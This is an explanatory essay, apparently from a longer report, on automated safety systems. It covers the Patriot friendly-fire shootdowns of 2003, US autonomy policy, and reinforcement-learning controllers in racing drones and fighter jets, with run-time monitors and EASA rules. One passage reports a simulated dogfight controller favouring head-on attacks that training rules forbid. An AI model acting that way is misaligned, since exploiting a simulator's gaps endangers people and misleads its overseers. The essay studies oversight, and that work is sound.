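Once the charges fire, nobody can undo the decision, and a fully autonomous system doesn't need a radio link through which anyone could override it. This is less alarming than it would be if the rules were secret or still changing, because safety officials and the company argue over them while the rocket is on the ground, test them against simulated failures, and load them in a file that people can read. Somebody now has to define erratic flight with a number weeks before the flight, when there is time to object, whereas an officer's judgement of it used to go unstated until the moment of decision. This doesn't settle who is responsible for a decision made in advance, but investigators can at least find out who approved the limit.

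The pause between launches also makes it much easier to require a review. Grounding the 737 MAX took hundreds of aircraft away from airlines that used them every day. Holding back a test rocket delays its maker's work and costs the company money, but does not leave passengers stranded.

The FAA doesn't always keep a rocket grounded until the investigation of a failure is finished. On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage failed on its seventh flight and dropped debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands. SpaceX said that it had lost contact before the vehicle broke any destruct rule, and that the safety system had later triggered on its own, as designed. After a safety review, the FAA let the company launch again on 6 March, while the investigation was still open, and that flight also lost its upper stage.

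## Patriot missile batteries and the friendly aircraft they shot down in 2003

A Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, fires at objects that belong to other people, whereas a rocket's autonomous safety system can destroy only the rocket that carries it, within limits the owner agreed to beforehand. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the battery's rule-based software had wrongly reported an incoming enemy missile.

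### Twenty seconds to decide

A crew has much less time to decide than a missile takes to arrive, because the interceptor also needs time to reach it. Suppose a radar first sees a missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1 kilometre per second. The crew want to destroy it at least 20 kilometres away, and their interceptor also averages 1 kilometre per second. The missile reaches the 20-kilometre line in 40 seconds, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, so

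time to decide = (60 − 20) ÷ 1 − 20 ÷ 1 = 20 seconds

The distances are invented, but the missile's speed, about three times the speed of sound, is realistic. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit during the war, gives this as the top speed of the Iraqi missiles. If ten such missiles arrived together, in what analysts call a saturation attack, the crew would have two seconds for each.

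A missed activation can be deadly. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that had grown while the battery's computer ran continuously for a long time. Specialists had already written a correction but hadn't treated it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

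### How a battery chooses its targets

Patriot's computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a radio challenge. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which replies with a code when a friendly radar interrogates it. Enemy missiles don't reply, so the software treats silence as a sign of a missile. Autoland similarly treats an unresponsive pilot as incapacitated.

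Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station see the result as a symbol on their screens. They are supposed to add what the computer doesn't know about the situation and then apply the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when they may fire.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with air and missile defence systems for more than 35 years, describes two modes for firing a Patriot battery. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator "on the loop". In both modes, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

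In automatic mode, an operator has few chances to influence the process other than by stopping it. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles were too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley writes that the Army left that war complacent about the system.

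### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew believed that they were the target, because such missiles home in on radars, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

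The battery interrogated the Tornado's encrypted transponder and got no reply. The board concluded that the transponder had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and that the airmen didn't know. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. Those codes would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's transponder was still working.

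The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider airspace. The object met every criterion for a missile and the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot in self-defence, so they fired. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

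A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at its radar, but nobody was hurt. In April, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing. He argued that crews who can't tell a missile from an aeroplane need "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

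### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They told batteries to leave their computers in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. This precaution helped cause the second shootdown ten days later.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, shortly after midnight. One battery reported an incoming missile, and its battalion's command centre also classified the object as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, reported that the missile was heading for it. The official summary from US Central Command, which ran the war, describes the operators as "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile" (quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation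 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

Hawley explains that the apparent missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. According to Riggs, the symbol on the second battery's screens looked more credible than earlier false tracks. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.

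The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found White's jet.

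Central Command's simpler summary states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's main claim that the order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch.

The crew could have opened a display with more data about the track, including whether the object's speed matched that of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. None of the published accounts gives the time in seconds.

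A battery about 100 miles further south had more time. When the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed to a missile, the battery's officers delayed despite orders to launch, looked at the flight data, and didn't fire. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

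These two decisions suggest that a few more seconds, or a little more suspicion, could have saved White. The officers who fired on 2 April had less time and were less suspicious. They were also guarding a place where intelligence briefings had predicted attacks with chemical warheads, so waiting could have been disastrous if the missile had been real.

### Control without independent information

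At least formally, people decided to fire the missile that killed the Tornado's crew. The board's summary doesn't specify the battery's mode, but it says the soldiers had a minute to decide and then launched the missile. However, the symbol, the track and the missing reply all came to them through Patriot itself. They could refuse to fire only by distrusting their equipment in general, and their training had taught them to trust it.

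The tactical director's evidence on 2 April was weaker than it seemed. Two batteries and his own command centre agreed, but they were passing each other a false track created by radar interference. Suppose each of three sources reports a false missile once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. If their errors have the same cause, they may be wrong together once in 100. The situation on 2 April was closer to the second case.

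Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, later cited a Navy commander's letter in court to argue that an AWACS radar aircraft had been correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. But the military had not connected the Patriot batteries to AWACS. Rocket Lab similarly lost its first Electron rocket because good tracking data didn't reach the people who had to decide.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

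The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and cited the number of friendly aircraft as a large part of the problem. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's operators had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software makes sense.

The table shows why the same software can be trustworthy in one war but not in another. The error rates and the war with 900 missiles are hypothetical.

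| Friendly flights that the software takes for missiles | False missiles in 41,000 flights | Share of "missiles" that are false, with 9 real ones | Share that are false, with 900 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have made almost a third of the missile symbols false in the conditions of 2003. Many of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could detect each flight, so there were millions of opportunities for error. Patriot fired in 11 engagements and hit a friendly aircraft in two of them. There were more than two false symbols, because crews held their fire on some.

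### Two reviews, one diagnosis

The British board studied one shootdown and the American one studied the whole system, but their findings largely agree.

| | British board of inquiry | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had | The software, displays and operating rules were a poor match for the war |
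| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder had failed, and the battery lacked the unencrypted codes | The encrypted system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises |
| Training and trust | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms | Operators learned to trust the software of a largely automatic system |
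| Shared information | The battery had no direct links to headquarters | Air defence systems did not reliably share what they saw |
| Main remedies | Study how the Tornado's transponder can fail, coordinate the planning and use of airspace more closely | Fix the encrypted system, create safe corridors for returning aircraft, give operators more control |

The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British board's work, also wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controlling authority after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of transponder failure.

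A British defence minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The Tornado would probably have survived if, for example, its transponder had worked, the criteria had been narrower or the crew had taken longer to fire. The board could criticise the criteria because engineers had written them as rules, although its public summary doesn't disclose them.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, but *Machine Failing* argues that even more experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. It traces the main fault to how the Army and Raytheon had developed the software years earlier, with soldiers testing it only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley agrees about the development process and shares Bainbridge's doubt that people who mostly watch a machine can take over well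 when it fails. He holds that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if someone is supposed to be supervising it. More control would therefore help mainly if operators also got better information and learned when to doubt the system. The southern battery that held its fire had more time and used it to look at the data.

### The warnings before the war

Most of what the reviewers found was already known to someone. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Before the war, Riggs was in a command centre in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers watching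 a missile symbol. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F/A-18.

Hawley had warned about automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account, but the test results and the Jordan report support the broader point that people had identified the danger in time. As with the near-collision in Japan before Überlingen, the warning didn't lead to a change before others died.

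After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Army also added checks to the firing process and began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

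### Secrets and responsibility

Investigators had poor records. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in the unit that shot down White was working. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report remains classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release even a summary of its findings on White's death, and the summary did not explain how operators mistook a jet for a faster missile.

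The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and that nobody was charged or disciplined. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, didn't want the soldiers punished. He blamed the Army for not warning pilots that its radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

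White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon, alleging that the company had known about the defects. Raytheon answered that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that Army operators could have prevented the accident. It listed what it saw as the Army's failures, including not checking the track data and not ordering the interceptor to destroy itself. It also suggested that White might not have switched on his transponder. No court ever tested these arguments.

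The Secretary of the Army declared that the details of Patriot's identification software and its rules of engagement were state secrets. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Stearns (2008) accepted that White's family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without the secret material. The crews, the Army and the manufacturer had each pointed to another cause, and nobody had to answer for the shootdown in court, a problem related to what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

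The US Navy disclosed more, and faster, about a similar accident. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. The group had been facing missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The Navy removed the ship's captain the next month but declined to disclose any other measures against individuals. The investigating admiral recommended sending his report to dozens of units so they could change their practices. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy later published summary findings on this and the carrier group's other accidents.

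### What US policy allows

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service.

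The 2023 version exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review. They must operate under human supervision, target objects and not people, and defend a crewed base or vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack. Patriot's automatic mode largely fits this description. But the limit to objects would not have protected the men who died in 2003, because it depends on the software classifying targets correctly, and the software classified their aircraft as missiles.

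An older standard, "positive human control", was no more precise. Hawley writes that systems such as Patriot had to operate under it for about 20 years before 2017, though nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, he says, it could mean little more than having a person at the controls.

The policy may soon change or may already have changed. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story reproduced by Formosa Deportiva. The deadline passed in early September. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, describes a June order that is probably the same document. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people can't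 agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot can select and strike targets autonomously in automatic mode, so the official's statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes rule-based software or the Army no longer uses that mode. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports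 that officials set deadlines for it in December.

### Should the battery fire first?

Few people know Patriot's failures better than Hawley, and he still supports automatic fire against a saturation attack. Operators approving each shot would fall behind, and missiles would get through. But the Army left automatic mode on in a war with nine missiles in 30 days. Crews could have kept it for saturation attacks, but the attacker chooses when those begin, so a crew would have to change modes under fire. On 2 April, the tactical director lost track of the mode even with a single false missile on his screen. In semi-automatic mode, he could have readied a launcher without firing it, but automatic mode didn't allow that.

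The main objection to automatic fire is that its errors kill people the system wasn't protecting, such as the Tornado's crew, and a later review can't undo those deaths. Defenders of automatic fire can reply that deaths from missiles can't be undone either. A single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, whereas in 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. People also shoot down the wrong aircraft when they have longer to think. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had about four minutes before they mistakenly fired on an Iranian airliner.

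That reply shows that Patriot was worth having, but not that it had to fire without approval. Showing that would require comparing automatic mode with the same battery under tighter control. The Air Force's restrictions after White's death could have provided that comparison, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so there is no evidence from the war of how much harm waiting for permission would have done.

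## Fighter jets and racing drones flown by learned software

The British board that reviewed the Tornado shootdown could criticise Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile because engineers had written them down. A learned controller has no written criteria of this kind. Engineers choose what to reward, and a computer trains the controller in simulation, producing a long list of numbers that turns sensor readings into commands. Controllers like this have beaten champion pilots in drone races and flown fighter jets in mock combat. None of the take-over systems described so far uses a learned controller.

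### How practice replaces a written rule

The training method is called reinforcement learning. The controller acts, and a program scores what happens next, then adjusts the controller so that actions with good results become more likely. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes each step for Swift, a four-rotor drone that races through a series of square gates.

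Swift's controller is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. It receives 31 numbers describing the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the positions of the next gate's corners, and the previous command. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and the drone's rotation rate about each axis. The network has two layers of 128 units and only about 21,000 adjustable weights, while many learned systems have millions or billions.

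During training, a simulated drone flies the course and receives a reward at every step:

reward = progress towards the gate + keeping the gate in view + smooth commands − crash penalty

A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The program adjusts the controller's weights to make an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. Swift's team ran 100 simulated drones at once for 100 million steps in total, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then discarded the critic and kept the controller.

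The reward is based on distance for progress and has no term for speed, so a slow lap and a fast lap receive the same progress reward. Flying faster still increases the total reward, partly because each attempt ends after 1,500 steps and a faster drone covers more of the course in that time.

The designers build their values into the controller through the penalties they set. In a hypothetical example, progress earns one point per metre. A cautious flying style covers 200 metres per attempt, and a bold one covers 220 but sometimes crashes halfway. With Swift's crash penalty of 5 points, the bold style would score higher on average unless it crashed in more than about 17% of attempts. For the cautious style to score higher when the bold one crashes in only 1% of attempts, the engineers would have to raise the penalty to about 1,900 points. As with ACAS X's computed table, a reviewer can ask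 who chose the penalty and why, but can't tell from the penalty alone what the controller will do in a given turn.

### Swift against three champions

A controller trained only in simulation tends to fail in a real drone, because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong and real sensors make errors. Swift's team flew about 50 seconds of real laps in a hall with a motion-capture system, which tracked the drone precisely from outside. They measured how far the drone's own estimates were off and how its movements differed from the simulated ones. Then they added those errors to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

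Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other methods, two learned and one that followed a precomputed path. All four finished the course in an idealised simulation, but once the team added realistic errors or aerodynamics, none of the other three completed a lap. Some of that gap reflects the real flight data that only Swift had, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably when the team gave the others the same model of sensor errors.

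The three human champions had a week to practise on the track. Each race was three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, by half a second. But its 15 wins in 25 races are not overwhelming evidence that it was better, because 25 coin tosses would give at least 15 heads about one time in five. Eight of its ten losses came from crashes, four into the opponent and four into a gate. Only two came from being slower, so Swift was usually faster when it didn't crash.

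Swift had no information about its opponent. It flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots often recovered from crashes that left the drone able to fly, but Swift couldn't. A change in lighting could also cause its gate detector to fail.

### The race in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, the organisers of a drone race in Abu Dhabi banned the outside help that Swift's team had used in training. They supplied the drones, each with a single forward camera and inertial sensors. Teams could not use motion capture at any stage or measure the track precisely. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the winning software, which they developed at Delft University of Technology.

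Their learned controller is a network with three layers of 64 units. It commands the motors directly, 500 times a second, whereas Swift's sent its commands to a conventional program that ran the motors. The team varied the physical properties of the simulated drone because a controller that can fly many different versions has a good chance of flying the real one. In nearly every version, most of these properties were changed by 40% or more.

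The course was two laps of 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. After beating the other AI teams in a time trial, the Delft drone faced three human world champions in a knockout.

| Round | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | No time recorded |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | No time recorded |
| Final | No time recorded | No time recorded |

The best human time in the other heats was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster, but none of the champions it beat recorded a finishing time against it. The drone didn't record a finishing time in the final either, so it presumably won by getting further round the course.

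The team had trained several versions and named each after its best time. M23, the most reliable, completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of the failures to development problems or hardware. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven. The team chose speed against the human pilots, flying M17 in the quarter-final and then M16, a retrained version of M17. People weighed winning against crashing when they set the rewards and picked the version, rather than leaving the network to do so during the race.

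The same event included a race among four AI drones, in which the Delft drone came third. It took off first, caught up with the slower drones, and flew into one of them because it could not detect other drones.

### Learned controllers in real fighters

The fighter tests were more ambitious than the races, but the public knows much less about them. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged simulated dogfights between learned controllers from eight teams. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, with guns as the only weapons. The published result overstated the software's ability. The controller received exact data on its opponent's position, which real sensors don't provide. It also favoured head-on gun attacks that endangered no one in the simulator but that training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

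DARPA and the US Air Force then put learned controllers into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. In December 2022, the controllers flew the real jet against simulated opponents. In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024 and said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

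DARPA reported 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the controller off, but DARPA says they never needed to during the dogfights. The tests therefore showed that a learned controller could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without alarming its safety pilots. DARPA didn't disclose who won, so outsiders can't judge how well the controller fought.

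Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, announced in June 2025 that Centaur, software from the German defence company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E on three test flights. The flights simulated long-range combat, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and cued the pilot aboard to fire. It faced simulated opponents at first and a real Gripen D on the third flight. The companies sell the products they were testing and published no score.

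Letting the pilot decide whether to fire is a weak safeguard if, like the Patriot crews, the pilot has no information about the target except what the system provides.

Safety pilots also have to notice trouble in time. At a 2026 conference, Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued that people are poor at watching for rare failures. She also complained, according to Aerospace America (2026), that most automated systems can't detect when they are reaching their limits and signal for help. Test pilots on a short flight, expecting something to go wrong, are about the best monitors available, and a squadron pilot several hours into a routine mission would probably do worse.

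### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can partly offset that weakness with run-time assurance. A simple monitor, verified by proof or thorough testing, lets the learned controller fly until the aircraft nears a safety limit, then switches to a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is an early example, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

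An aircraft is recoverable if the backup manoeuvre, started now, would keep it within its limits. At each check, the monitor works out whether the aircraft will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the controller commands in between. If so, the controller keeps flying; otherwise the backup starts immediately, while the aircraft is still recoverable. An aircraft that starts out recoverable therefore always stays within its limits.

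That argument doesn't depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so the method suits software that nobody can interpret. Engineers can also retrain or replace the controller without proving the monitor's guarantee again.

The price is interference. Suppose a racing drone is flying at a wall at 28 metres per second, roughly the Delft drone's top speed, and its backup manoeuvre is to brake at 3 g. Suppose also that the monitor's checks and the drone's response together take 0.12 seconds. Then

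distance needed = v × delay + v²/(2a) = 28 × 0.12 + 28²/(2 × 29.4) ≈ 17 metres

where v is the speed and a the braking acceleration. That is more than half the width of the hall in Abu Dhabi. A monitor with this rule would keep taking control from a racing drone, whose skill consists largely of flying close to solid objects at full speed. The engineers could assume harder braking or accept a smaller margin, but then the guarantee would hold in fewer conditions.

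The guarantee also depends on the information the monitor receives. In Abu Dhabi, hard turns overloaded the Delft drone's accelerometer, and its position estimate became so inaccurate that the drone crashed. A monitor using the same estimate could have classified the drone as recoverable until it hit the gate. The F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 lost its collision protection because that system also relied on shared equipment.

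Other aircraft are harder to allow for than walls because, in a dogfight, whether a jet can still avoid a collision depends on what the other pilot does next. A monitor designed for the worst the other pilot could do will break off nearly every close engagement, while one designed for a cooperative pilot can't guarantee that the jet will avoid a collision if that pilot doesn't cooperate.

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits written into it. It can stop a jet from hitting the ground, but the controller may still lose the fight, run low on fuel far from base or pursue the wrong aircraft. No limit on height or speed would have kept a missile battery from firing at a friendly Tornado. A limit that prevented this mistake would have needed a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft, which the battery lacked.

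### What engineers can learn from a log

After a test flight, engineers compare the sensor readings, the controller's commands and the vehicle's actual path. The Delft team had no outside record of that path, so they used the gates to check the drone's estimate of its position. For each camera image, they calculated where the gates should have appeared if the estimate was right, and compared this with where the gates actually appeared. A poor match meant that the estimate, or the assumed angle of the camera, was wrong.

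They identified the overloaded accelerometer from the logs. It could measure up to 16 g, but the combined acceleration from the drone's thrust and vibration sometimes exceeded that. They changed the software to use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the readings became implausible. Bahnam and colleagues report that M17 crashed on two of four flights before the change and on none of three after it.

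Three good flights are weak evidence, because a drone that still crashed half the time would complete three in a row one time in eight. The replay is better evidence. When the team ran the corrected software on the log of an earlier crash, its estimated path followed the drone's real path into the gate, while the old software's estimate had drifted away from it.

The team traced two other crashes to camera cables that bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference. Across ten flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted.

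In each of these cases, the review succeeded because the fault lay outside the learned controller. The accelerometer has a known range, engineers wrote the software that estimates position, and anyone can inspect a cable. The controller acted on bad information. If it had steered into a gate despite correct information, the log would have shown the inputs and the command but not why those inputs led to that command.

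Engineers can read every weight in the network, but no single weight represents an instruction such as "turn late at the lower gate". Each weight affects the commands in almost every situation, and each command results from thousands of weights together.

In a manoeuvre called the split-S, in which the drone dives through a half-loop, Swift turned more tightly than the champions and gained time. Although Kaufmann and colleagues had built the controller, chosen its rewards and recorded its flights, they still had to infer why it flew this way. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that it plans further ahead than people do.

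A reviewer can replay the moment before a crash with the gate slightly to the left, or the drone slightly slower, to see when the command changes. This can reveal a lot about one accident, but it can't cover every combination of inputs, because trying just ten values for each of Swift's 31 inputs would take 10³¹ replays.

Replays in simulation are also limited by the simulator's accuracy, which can be good for performance but poor for safety. The Delft team's simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce the vision system's errors.

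### Why retraining starts the count again

When engineers change a written rule, they can focus their tests on whatever depends on it, but retraining a network can change all its weights. The new version may handle the turn that caused the crash but do worse in a turn that used to be safe.

Retraining doesn't always change much. After Swift's team fine-tuned their controller a second time on new flight data, they had to compare the two versions in simulation to learn that the differences were negligible.

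Engineers need about 300 flights in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a new version of a controller fails less than once in 100 flights. M23 made 43 flights, and DARPA reported 21 for the whole X-62A campaign. If engineers retrain the controller after each problem, they may never fly one version often enough to learn how reliable it is. They can reuse some evidence from an earlier version if they can show that the new one behaves similarly, and a verified monitor makes the remaining uncertainty matter less.

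Besides the flight log, investigators would also need the exact version of the network, the rewards, the simulator and any real data used in training. Without these, they could describe the failure but would struggle to tell whether a badly chosen penalty, an unrealistic simulator or too little training had caused it.

### Scoring the moments when a pilot steps in

Flight testers lack a standard way to record how often, and how urgently, a person had to rescue an automated system. Buck Joslin, a former test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposes the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale. After an intervention, the pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions and arrives at a score. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), which published Joslin's proposal, gives these levels:

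| What the intervention avoided | Pilot used an existing procedure | Pilot had to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |
| Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |

If a pilot could handle a problem during a test by following a checklist, somebody had foreseen it, and engineers may be able to add it to the learned system's training. A problem that forced the pilot to improvise is probably one that nobody had thought to simulate.

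The evidence for the scale is thin so far. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to flight testers, Joslin explains that he couldn't get flight-test reports because companies keep them private, so he searched a NASA database of voluntary safety reports from pilots. He had to read the 139 results individually because some were irrelevant. The scores he assigned ranged from 1 to 5, with emergencies and minor problems about equally common. In one case that scored 5, the automation indicated that the aircraft was on course when it would have missed the runway. None of the reports concerned AI, and nobody had checked whether they were accurate.

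The scale also depends on judging what would have happened without the pilot, the same judgement that made it hard for the Air Force to decide what counted as a save. Pilots can also intervene wrongly, so Defense Acquisition Magazine calls for reviewers to check whether each intervention kept the aircraft safe or made it less safe.

Another gap, which is harder to close, is that a flight counts as normal on the scale if the pilot didn't intervene. If the software makes a dangerous decision and the pilot doesn't notice, but no accident follows, the flight gets the same result as one the software flew perfectly. To tell the two apart, reviewers would have to search the logs for near misses that nobody acted on and count how often the run-time monitor stepped in.

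### Europe's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not regulate military aircraft, but it has partly decided what evidence a learned system in civil aviation would need. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
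| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover evidence that a system works, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, so a person still oversees the system at the highest level they cover. EASA plans a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

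According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA based this work on guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, which did not yet cover reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the next edition, which adds both reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the person may be remote or not present (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. The guidance may shape later rules, but following it is not yet enough for an aircraft maker to get a Level 3 system approved.

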